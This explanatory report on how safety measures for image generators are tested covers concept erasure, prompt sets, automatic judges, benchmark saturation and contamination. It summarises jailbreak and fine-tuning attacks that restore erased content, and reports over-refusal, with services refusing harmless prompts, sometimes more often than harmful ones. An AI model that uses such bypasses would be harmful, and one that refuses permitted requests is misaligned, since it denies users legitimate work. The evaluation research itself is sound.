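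That conclusion covers the few methods available for FLUX.1 in late 2025. GEM came later, and Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to get around it. It did have the lowest rates of the six methods on three sets of old attack prompts, but those prompts had been optimised against Stable Diffusion, so the low rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they would be on that older model.

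### Ordinary fine-tuning

People who download an open model often train it further on a few pictures, for example to reproduce a drawing style or show a particular product. The SPQR benchmark tests safeguards before and after this kind of fine-tuning. Safeguards that worked at first became weaker afterwards, even though the fine-tuning wasn't meant to remove them. A developer who tests the model only at release could overestimate the protection in the copies people use.

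Further training can bring back an erased concept, even when that training is meant to erase it. Braun and colleagues saved copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at several points during erasure. With the erasure methods RECE and MACE, they saw traces of the removed celebrities return as the process continued.

Jiang and colleagues showed that a small amount of deliberate retraining can also restore an erased concept in FLUX.1, which is a transformer. Their results don't establish how often harmless fine-tuning would do so by accident. Measuring that would require training FLUX.1 on ordinary pictures after erasure and repeating the original safety test. The result would matter for a hosted service only if the company fine-tuned the model or let its customers do so.

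### Changes between versions of Stable Diffusion

Model updates can also change safety without any added erasure. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared successive versions of Stable Diffusion and found that updates reduced the number of unsafe images but worsened gender bias. Detectors trained to recognise fake images from earlier versions also performed poorly on images from later ones.

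*T2I-RiskyPrompt* shows that the improvement in unsafe images within one model family doesn't extend to newer models in general. The detectors' failure is more relevant to concept erasure, because developers fitted the detectors to images from particular versions, much as UCE's developers fitted their edit to particular layers, so an update could unintentionally make either one less effective.

### What recurs across designs

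Erasing a specific person or character works well on both designs. In tests by Braun and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE reduced the recognition rate for ten celebrities from 92% to 0.4%. On FLUX.1, Grebe and colleagues generated 100 images after erasing Albert Einstein and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It recognised Einstein in none of the images after UCE and in one after ESD. But when prompts plainly requested nudity, UCE only reduced the number of unsafe images from 77 to 73 out of 100.

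This is probably because prompts for Einstein nearly always include his name, while people can ask for nudity in many ways. The AEGIS paper measured how far ESD changed Stable Diffusion 1.4's predictions for related words. Erasing "nudity" clearly affected "naked" but had much less effect on "sexual" and "erotic". The longer phrase in the FLUX.1 tests addressed the same problem. It reduced EraseFlow's unsafe images on *T2I-RiskyPrompt* from 36.7% to 20.4%, though it didn't help ESD there.

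Stronger erasure also tends to do more damage to other images on both designs. Researchers often measure this damage with FID, a score for how much a set of images differs from a reference set (lower is better). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a method called SalUn cut success on the Ring-A-Bell prompts to 7%, but raised the model's FID from 16.7 to 33.6. On FLUX.1, one GEM setting eliminated unsafe images from the plain requests and had an FID of 16.1, while the setting in Grebe and colleagues' main results left ten unsafe images and had an FID of 8.2. The two papers use different reference images, so FID scores are only comparable within each model. The damage also varies between methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS resisted attacks better than SalUn with an FID of only 17.4.

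The rankings carry over much less well. UCE clearly beat ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in both comparisons, but on FLUX.1 the order depended on the words being erased. Even GEM's lead over EraseFlow didn't always hold. With the longer phrase, EraseFlow left fewer unsafe images on I2P (5.7%) than a gentler setting of GEM (7.8%), though it changed ordinary images more. A developer working with FLUX.1 can use the research on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to decide what to test, such as synonyms, unrelated images and the effects of fine-tuning, but needs tests on FLUX.1 itself to choose a method and its settings.

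## What do the fixed prompt sets and automatic judges measure?

Much of the evidence on concept erasure comes from the I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector. Most I2P prompts contain no request for sexual or violent content. In one published count, nearly two thirds of NudeNet's detections were armpits and bellies. A low score can therefore mean the safeguard works, the prompts were weak, or the detector was wrong.

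### Where the prompts came from

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, a set of prompts taken from Lexica, a public site where people could search Stable Diffusion images and see the prompts behind them. The researchers searched for 26 words and phrases on seven subjects, including hate, self-harm and sexual content, and took the prompts of up to 250 top images for each search. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

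I2P's prompts came from Lexica, which ranked results by how well the image matched the search phrase, regardless of the prompt's wording. A prompt could therefore enter I2P because Stable Diffusion had once made a disturbing picture from it, even if the user hadn't asked for one. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Such prompts suited Schramowski and colleagues, who wanted to know how often the model produces inappropriate images unexpectedly. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their classifiers marked 39% of the images as inappropriate.

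Researchers now often use I2P to test resistance to deliberate misuse, though it is less suitable for that. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakDiffBench*, had people relabel the prompts. The annotators put 36.3% in a category for safe or irrelevant prompts and 35.1% under copyright, which I2P doesn't cover. They labelled only 122 prompts as sexual, compared with 931 in I2P's own labels. This may help explain why unedited FLUX.1 produced unsafe images for only about a fifth of those 931 prompts in tests by Grebe and colleagues.

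The prompts in NSFW-200 are clearer requests for unsafe images. In 2023, the SneakyPrompt team had GPT-4 write 200 prompts for pornographic and violent images to test the safety filters of image generators. The annotators for JailbreakDiffBench labelled all 200 as sexual and kept 183 for their benchmark. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) kept 182 after a separate check. The set is small and covers little besides sex.

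Papers that report results "on I2P" may also have used different prompts. Some use all 4,703 prompts, and others use only the 931 sexual ones. The hyperbolic-geometry paper keeps only sexual prompts with a nudity score above 50% and violent prompts with an inappropriateness score above 50%. Selecting prompts this way would normally raise the success rate on any model.

### Prompts that cannot fail

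*T2I-RiskyPrompt* measured how often each prompt set leads to a risky image when there is no safeguard. It generated one image per prompt on each of eight open models and used two classifiers to find the risky ones. On average, 32.0% of the I2P images were risky, compared with 74.1% for the paper's new prompt set.

This difference can make the same safeguard look strong or weak. Suppose that only 320 of 1,000 prompts can produce a risky image, and that a safeguard stops half of the risky images.

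| | 320 working prompts | 741 working prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky images without the safeguard | 320 | 741 |
| Risky images with the safeguard | 160 | about 370 |
| Attack success rate with the safeguard | 16% | 37% |
| Share of outputs that are safe | 84% | 63% |

On the weaker set, a paper could report that 84% of outputs were safe, but 68% would have been safe with no safeguard at all. (In practice, prompts don't divide so neatly. As *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out, one prompt can give safe and unsafe images with different random seeds.)

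Comparing the result with the unprotected model partly solves the problem, since the reduction is half in both cases. But the reduction also depends on the kind of prompt. In tests by Grebe and colleagues on FLUX.1, EraseAnything cut unsafe images by 12% on I2P and by 45% on plain requests for nudity. The plain requests probably contained words close to the erased concept, which many I2P prompts lack. So even a correctly calculated reduction on I2P may poorly predict how a safeguard handles direct requests.

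### Are more capable models riskier?

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also compared the eight models by risk ratio, the share of prompts that gave at least one risky image in two attempts. The ratio was 0.790 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.889 for FLUX and 0.923 for Stable Diffusion 3. The paper concludes from these ratios that more capable models tend to be riskier.

The way the team chose the prompts favours this conclusion. They generated four images from each candidate prompt, two on Stable Diffusion 3 and two on FLUX, and discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended harmful content. If two models are equally easy to misuse and researchers keep only the prompts that worked on one of them, that model will seem easier to misuse when both are tested.

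The paper's supplement includes results for the same models on five older prompt sets: Unsafe Diffusion, I2P, T2VSafetyBench, SafeSora and T2ISafety. The table shows the share of images that the classifiers marked as risky.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.447 | 0.422 | 0.346 |
| I2P | 0.336 | 0.321 | 0.231 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 0.520 | 0.512 | 0.468 |
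| SafeSora | 0.589 | 0.564 | 0.454 |
| T2ISafety | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.447 |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 0.690 | 0.785 | 0.758 |

Of the three models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the largest number of risky images on all five older sets, and FLUX produced the smallest. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX produced more than Stable Diffusion 1.4 only on the set that was filtered using those two models. The comparison also reused one of the two random seeds from the filtering stage, so the last row may include some of the images that got the prompts accepted. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion could be biased the other way, toward Stable Diffusion 1.4, because their prompts come from Lexica, but T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora were designed for video generators and shouldn't share that bias.

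Selection probably doesn't fully explain the results. CogView4, Janus-Pro and HiDream weren't used in the filtering, yet their risk ratios of 0.881 to 0.903 are also higher than Stable Diffusion 1.4's. GPT-4o rewrote most of the prompts into clear, detailed descriptions, which may suit newer models. The results also vary by subject. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the highest ratio of all eight models for explicit pornography, at 0.976, but its ratio for logos was 0.737, compared with 0.982 for Stable Diffusion 3. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that newer models are riskier when the harmful image is hard to draw.

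After comparing eight models, the team tested all its safeguards, filters and attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nearly half of the prompts about illegal trade produced no risky image on that model in two attempts, even without a safeguard, so again many prompts could not show whether a safeguard works. One of the filters, a keyword list, cut the overall risk ratio from 0.790 to 0.119. But the team had taken the keywords from the test prompts, so the list would probably do worse on other prompts.

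### What a nudity detector counts

NudeNet gives each body part it detects a confidence score. Researchers decide which parts count and how high the score has to be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies.

The choice of which body parts to count can reverse a comparison. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 detections for its base model on I2P, including 485 of armpits, 195 of bellies and 3 of genitalia. The model treated with UCE looks much safer by total detections, with 646, but slightly worse when only female breasts and genitalia are counted, with 325 compared with 286 for the base model.

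Detection thresholds also differ. Li and colleagues count any exposed body part with a score above 0.45, while Grebe and colleagues use 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet produces so many false positives at lower thresholds.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*VisualErase*, 2026) examined these false alarms after erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Under one attack, NudeNet marked 36 of 118 cases as nude, while a stricter procedure that combined NudeNet with a multimodal model marked none. The false alarms included blurred areas, male torsos, suits of armour and puppets. On a small set of images with human labels, the stricter procedure found 15 of 19 nude images and raised no false alarms, though Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same set. They also had a stake in the choice of judge,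 because by NudeNet's count three earlier methods resisted this attack better than theirs.

Newer models may make the problem worse. Farashah and colleagues generated images with the unedited FLUX.1 from three sets of attack prompts, then scored the same images with NudeNet and with LlavaGuard, a multimodal model trained to assess safety.

| Attack prompts | Unsafe by NudeNet | Unsafe by LlavaGuard |
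|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 20.7% |

Farashah and colleagues looked at images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They suggest that FLUX.1's more realistic skin may trigger the detector. They still used NudeNet for their main results so that these could be compared with earlier work on Stable Diffusion.

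LlavaGuard also makes mistakes, and found only 45% of harmful images in tests by Jin and colleagues. If it also missed half of the unsafe FLUX.1 images, the true rate of unsafe images would be about 23% for the MMA-Diffusion prompts, far below NudeNet's 67.9%. For the Ring-A-Bell prompts it would be about 94%, which is above NudeNet's figure. So NudeNet clearly overcounts on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, but may not on the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

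These false alarms also affect the evidence that ESD and UCE leave most of the nudity in FLUX.1, because Grebe and colleagues measured it with NudeNet. Some of the images NudeNet still flagged on I2P could show clothed people. False alarms are less likely to explain the result for plain requests, since those prompts ask for nudity.

A judge can also count a damaged image as a successful erasure. Farashah and colleagues measured how often models still produced a face after researchers had erased celebrities from them. With ESD, between 66% and 74% of the images contained a detectable face. The rest had no detectable face, which explains part of ESD's apparent success.

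### Judges compared with people

Automatic judges differ most in which subjects they detect. Q16, a classifier that Schramowski and colleagues used alongside NudeNet, detected 88.5% of the bloody images in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* but only 10.5% of the explicit pornography. A pornography detector detected 97.8% of the explicit images but only 2.2% of the bloody ones. Both detected less than 1% of the logo images. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* raised a small multimodal model's average accuracy from 71.0% to 91.8% by telling it exactly what to look for in each image. The 91.8% is for risky images, so it doesn't show how often the model would flag a harmless one.

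*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight judges on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated. It used the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-4V, a multimodal model, had the best overall score, 0.709. But in the hateful-image category it scored 0.423, below Q16's 0.533, and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images.

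The same benchmark shows that a judge can be less accurate on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. For sexual content, NudeNet's F1 score was 0.650 on web images and 0.596 on AI-generated ones. Another detector trained on web images scored 0.783 on web images and 0.678 on AI-generated ones, while a detector trained on AI-generated images scored 0.692 and 0.815. Qu and colleagues found that the judges trained on web images often missed nudity in a painted style or in grids of small pictures.

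Those AI-generated images came from Lexica, so they provide little evidence about the output of a model from 2026. The direction of a judge's errors can also change. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on real images and found 68% accuracy, with far more misses than false alarms. Farashah and colleagues found conspicuous false alarms on FLUX.1. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's errors on old images and apply the same correction to new ones.

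Jin and colleagues checked image judges against human labels on more than 11,000 AI-generated images. GPT-4o agreed with people 92.0% of the time and Q16 68.6%. Two error rates matter for a benchmark: the hit rate h, the share of harmful images that the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless images that it flags. If the real share of harmful images is r, the benchmark will report

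measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose a safeguard reduces the real share from 32% to 4%, and the judges make errors at the rates that Jin and colleagues found.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 32.0% | 4.0% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 29.6% | 6.2% | 79% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 17.4% | 7.7% | 56% |

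Q16 makes the unprotected model look safer than it is and the protected one look less safe. Its designers didn't intend it to detect nudity, so it catches a smaller share of the unsafe images in a mixed set like this one. It also raises false alarms, and would flag 6.4% of images even with a perfect safeguard. Schramowski and colleagues ran into this problem with their strongest setting, which left 9% of images marked as inappropriate, about the same as their estimate of the false-alarm rate.

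Jin and colleagues also had people check the results of five attacks on seven image generators. The human-verified success rate was never higher than GPT-4o's rate and never more than half a percentage point lower. That it was never higher suggests that people reviewed only the images GPT-4o had already flagged. Such a review finds false alarms but not misses. The choice between bypass rate and attack success made a much bigger difference than the human check did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA got past the filters with 57% of the prompts, but only 8% led to an image that people confirmed as harmful.

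Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The annotators for UnsafeBench had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some disagreements between a judge and the human labels are therefore about what counts as unsafe.

### Prompts written for the model under test

A fixed prompt set gives every model the same test, but a determined user will try something else when the first prompt fails. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared a group of AI agents, which revise their tests after each round, with five other ways of generating prompts. The target was Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD had erased one of ten concepts. Each method produced 100 images per concept.

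The erased concept appeared in an average of 51.1% of the agents' images, compared with 12.6% to 45.9% for the other methods. But the agents recovered violence in 20% of images, while JailFuzzer recovered it in 69%. On SDXL, 32.5% of the agents' test strategies exposed at least one failure, compared with 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

When GPT-5 simply wrote prompts aimed at nudity, 7% of the images from the edited model contained it, compared with 84% for the most successful method in this study. (NudeNet was the judge for nudity, so both figures may include false alarms.) A prompt list that a language model writes in one go, as GPT-4 did for NSFW-200, could therefore make an erasure method look much safer than it is. The study didn't include I2P among its methods, so it doesn't show how many failures a fixed set would miss. Adaptive tests give each model different prompts, which makes a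 small difference between two models hard to interpret.

### What the old sets leave out

I2P and NSFW-200 contain only written prompts, so they can't test image editing. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to disguise Taylor Swift's identity in a photograph. The service generated an image but blocked it, then blocked a reworded request before generation under a rule about public figures. The request was meant to protect her identity, and an attack success rate doesn't measure the downside of refusing harmless requests.

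Neither set has a category for real people. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) included ten prompts that put public figures in inappropriate contexts, and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has a category for political figures. But a model usually can't depict a private person from a name alone, so testing for the kind of abuse that happened with Grok requires photographs of consenting people or images of invented ones.

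The old sets don't test for harmful text in images either. The logo prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* cover a small part of this gap. A fake newspaper front page is harder to judge because its only unsafe content may be a false headline. The judge has to read the headline and check whether it is true, which a detector of body parts or violence can't do.

Video also needs its own tests. Jin and colleagues designed their benchmark to support video generators, but their published attack results cover only image models. Prompts from T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora could help test video generators, provided the judge evaluates the whole clip. Each frame might pass an image check even if the sequence shows how to make a weapon.

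## When does a safety benchmark stop telling systems apart?

Even with good prompts and an accurate judge, a benchmark can't show which system is safest if they all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that can be expected. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can separate systems again if a new kind of model scores much higher, such as 70% when the five best models had all scored about 40%. There is very little room for such an improvement when the top five already score 99%.

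### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculate a saturation index, S, from the best score s<sub>1</sub> and the k-th best score s<sub>k</sub>, where k is normally five. For a test with n items:

standard error = √( [s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>k</sub>(1 − s<sub>k</sub>)] / √n )

R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>k</sub>) / standard error

S = exp(−R²)

The standard error is roughly the gap that luck alone would produce. If the first and fifth systems have equal scores, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0, reaching about 0.02 when the gap is just large enough to pass the usual 95% significance test. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, very high when it is at least 0.9, and very low when it is below 0.01.

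The textbook formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated just because of their size. As a result, a benchmark with 200 items is treated as if it had about 14, and it can count as saturated on the index even when an ordinary statistical test would separate the systems.

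On the mathematics benchmark Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92. LiveBench has a higher S, 0.99, but its top models scored only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as probably stagnated. The index depends on how tightly the scores cluster and hardly at all on how high they are, so users have to judge separately whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnated.

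### Sixty text benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 where it was very high. Saturation was at least high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when they analysed all the benchmarks' properties together.

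The other was the number of items. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Keeping the test items private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to tell.

The figure of 29 also depends on the settings. Replacing √n with n keeps the benchmarks in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same band on the five-band saturation scale. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

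All 60 benchmarks consist of text, and few concern safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that several language models scored above 95% on some safety benchmarks, but none did on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or WMDP-Bio.

Readers often can't check whether one system's lead over another is just chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

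### The index applied to image attacks

The same calculation works for the eleven attacks that Sheng and colleagues ran under common rules, if the attacks take the place of the models. The figures below again assume 200 prompts behind each rate. (That can't be exactly right, since no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 92.3%. Using 181, which fits nine of the eleven rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, hardly changes the results.)

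| Target | Strongest attack | Fifth strongest | S | S with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.5% | 63.0% | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.0% | 63.1% | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| SDXL | 96.7% | 75.7% | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-image-2 | 3.9% | 2.4% | 0.95 | 0.48 |

By this measure, the 2022 model is the better test because the top five attacks on it have clearly different scores. On GPT-image-2, the top five scores are so close that saturation is very high under the default formula and still moderate with the full n.

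But the low S for Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes almost entirely from the gap that separates DACA and R2A from all the other attacks. DACA and R2A are only 2.2 points apart, with an S of 0.95 for those two alone. The next five attacks lie within 3.8 points of each other, with an S of 0.96. So testing on the old model can separate groups of attacks but can't rank the attacks within a group, at least with 200 prompts. A paper that reports beating an earlier attack by two points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may have found no real difference.

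Results on GPT-image-2 distinguish some attacks, though not the top five. R2A would have succeeded about 8 times in 200 attempts, while three other attacks never succeeded. If R2A and one of those three were equally effective, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. But picking the best and worst of eleven attacks makes a large gap more likely by chance, so this is only moderate evidence of a difference.

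### Floors and ceilings

The attacks on GPT-image-2 score so close to zero that even a large relative difference between two of them is only a point or two. This is called a floor effect, and the same problem near 100% is a ceiling effect. A result can show either effect depending on the metric a paper reports, since an attack success rate near 0% corresponds to a safety score near 100%.

More prompts can help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> at the usual 95% level, a researcher needs roughly this many prompts for each attack:

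n = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Telling the first attack from the fifth takes about 23 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but about 2,100 on GPT-image-2. A paid service charges for every attempt, so researchers comparing attacks have a practical reason to prefer the old model.

Companies can also find too few unsafe images to tell models apart when they test their own services. In September, OpenAI reported that 1.09% of its test prompts led to an unsafe image with the main Images 2.5 model, 1.41% with the other 2.5 version and 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither new model differed significantly from the old one under McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. If the models are equally safe, each should do better on about half of those prompts. This test is usually more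 sensitive than comparing two percentages, but it still needs enough prompts with different outcomes, and unsafe images were rare.

OpenAI did find significant differences in how the models reached those low rates. Images 2.0 generated a safe image for 75.2% of the prompts, compared with 77.0% and 79.4% for the two new models, so their safeguards had less to block. When final rates are close to zero, measuring the earlier stages of a service can still show whether something has changed.

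Safety scores near 100% can also make large differences look small. A model that scores 99.9% fails on one prompt in a thousand, while a model that scores 95.7% fails on 43. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* addresses this by estimating how difficult each prompt is and how well it separates safer models from less safe ones. It then rates each model's safety, taking into account which prompts the model failed. On that scale, models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five standard units apart. However, the estimate for a nearly perfect model is based on very few failures, so one mistake by the judge could change it a lot.

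### Clear differences can still be misleading

A low S shows that a benchmark separates systems, but not that it separates them by the quality people care about. The attacks fall into clear groups on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their order there had no detectable relation to their order on GPT-image-2. There is therefore no reason to trust the older model's ranking as a guide to which attacks most threaten GPT-image-2. That claim should be tested on GPT-image-2 itself, but results from 200 prompts there show almost nothing about which attacks are the most threatening.

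Research on language models has a similar problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as used in the HELM Safety leaderboard. If the total score measured a single ability to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever made them. The audit found items where the likelihood of passing also depended on the developer. Some of this may be an artefact, because models from one company share training methods and the sample had only 11 models from Anthropic and 21 from OpenAI. But if the finding holds, the gap between two models' scores on the leaderboard could depend partly on which items it happens to contain.

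A benchmark can also reach its ceiling because of its test setup. SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer and PGJ all have published results of 100% on NSFW-200, so the gap between them is zero and S is 1. Under the common rules on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the three attacks scored 53.0%, 50.3% and 63.5%, and S falls to 0.60, or below 0.001 with the full n. Two of the published results are bypass rates, and the one for PGJ is from SDXL. The common rules revealed differences between the attacks without a newer target. So researchers who see several results of 100% should check the measure and the rest of the test setup before they replace the model.

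### Systems that refuse too much

A system can get a near-perfect safety score because its safeguards work or because it refuses almost everything. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models, a model generally earns a point on a harmful request by refusing it. A model that refused every request would therefore get full marks on the harmful ones. The study also includes tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, where such a model would do badly.

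Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, made this comparison for image generators. They wrote 1,785 harmful prompts and 4,600 harmless ones that sounded risky, and tested five systems on the harmful prompts and on 1,800 of the harmless ones. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if a majority of three AI judges considered the image harmless. These are the results for prompts about sexual content:

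| System | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 100.0% | 36.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 99.5% | 34.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 39.7% | 7.5% |

The first four systems are nearly tied on harmful prompts, but Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as DALL-E 3 did through the API. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would not have shown this difference.

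The harmless prompts were unusually difficult because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. Ordinary users would therefore see far fewer refusals. Cheng and colleagues also set FLUX1.1 Pro to its lowest tolerance for unsafe content, which may explain some of its refusals. A few of the prompts labeled harmless may have been harmful, although people who checked samples agreed with more than 92% of the harmless labels in every category.

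Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3 through the API did better than FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures. Across all nine subjects, it responded safely to 67.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.2% for FLUX1.1 Pro, and refused 18.5% of harmless ones, compared with 35.9%.

Two systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones: DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (74.0% versus 67.0%) and FLUX1.1 Pro (72.5% versus 58.4%). One of the refused prompts was for a video game scene about planning smuggling routes, while the matching prompt for a realistic scene got through. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is weak evidence of a good safeguard if the system refuses harmless prompts on the same subject at least as often.

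Newer services also differ in how often they return a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in images, got no picture from Google's Nano Banana 2 for 21.2% of its requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-image-2. For prompts about race, the rate for Nano Banana 2 was 44.0%, and the refused prompts included a neutral one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. These refusals distort the comparison of stereotypes, because Nano Banana 2's average leaves out many prompts that the other models answered.

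### Finding the reason for a near-perfect score

A third possible reason for a near-perfect score is that the test is too easy. Three extra measurements can help separate the explanations:

| Reason for the high score | Same prompts, safeguards off | New and harder prompts | Harmless prompts on the same subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | many unsafe images | few unsafe images | few refusals |
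| The test is too easy | few unsafe images | many unsafe images | few refusals |
| The system refuses too much | many unsafe images | few unsafe images | many refusals |

More than one reason can apply to the same system. The first column needs careful reading, because a model with filtered training data may produce few unsafe images even on a hard test. The harder prompts in the second column would then show whether the model still produces few unsafe images.

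Some of these measurements exist for GPT-image-2. OpenAI's April test included results before filtering, which show that at least some of the prompts were hard enough to test the safeguards. Outside researchers can't get such results for the eleven attacks. The low refusal rate in *IMPLICIT-Bench* makes it unlikely that the service refuses most requests, but those prompts were about stereotypes. A test of over-refusal would need harmless requests about nudity and violence, such as medical drawings or battle scenes.

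Success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, two recent services, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, were safe on only 52% and 40% of the T2ISafety prompts, respectively.

Some language-model developers already publish several of these measurements together. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic reports separate results for harmful requests, benign requests and a harder set of harmful requests. An image benchmark could do the same by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, as Cheng and colleagues did, and reporting the rates for both sets.

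## What happens when test prompts become known to developers?

A safeguard can also get a near-perfect score because its developers had already seen the test prompts. This is called contamination, and most of what researchers know about it comes from capability tests, such as mathematics exams for language models. Once the questions are on the web, companies may collect them along with other training data, and a model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, warns that nobody can undo this exposure and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), researchers deliberately trained language models on test questions. One model's accuracy rose by 6.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and by 32.6% on TruthfulQA, although its general ability to predict text hardly changed.

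Safety tests differ because every harmful request has the same correct response, which is not to produce the image. A filter can therefore pass by recognising the test prompts, or words that recur in them, without storing separate answers. Blocking those wordings does make it safer against people who type them, but a request for the same picture in other words may still get through.

Exposure to test prompts alone doesn't raise a model's safety score. An image model trained on harmful prompts with matching pictures would get better at drawing what the prompts describe. The score improves only if developers also mark the prompts as unsafe or train the model to respond with something else.

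### How test prompts reach a safeguard

Developers can train a filter on test prompts without realising it, because collections of harmful prompts circulate freely. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a filter for attacks on language models, got a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts new to all the filters, protectai-v2 scored below GuardNet's own filter, which had an AUC of 0.747. (AUC is the chance that a filter rates a random harmful prompt as riskier than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The two test sets also differ in content, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop.

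Other developers knowingly build a safeguard from the same prompt set they test it on. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite risky prompts using 3,390 of the 4,703 prompts in I2P. The main test used 300 I2P prompts, 50 on each of six subjects. I2P is large enough for the two groups to be separate, but even separate groups would come from the same website and the same searches, so success on the test is weak evidence about how the model handles requests from elsewhere. The paper also used the Q16 classifier in both training and testing, so the model could have learnt to exploit Q16's mistakes. It added a different judge for this reason, and also tested on a second prompt set.

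Developers can also know which subjects a test covers without training on its prompts. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) presents a safeguard trained to erase the seven kinds of content that I2P defines, then tests it on I2P. The training examples were synthetic, so they may not have included any I2P prompts, but the developers knew which subjects the test would cover. Developers also train some safeguards on attack prompts. This is a sensible way to build a defence, and it contaminates a test only if the test contains the same prompts or close variants.

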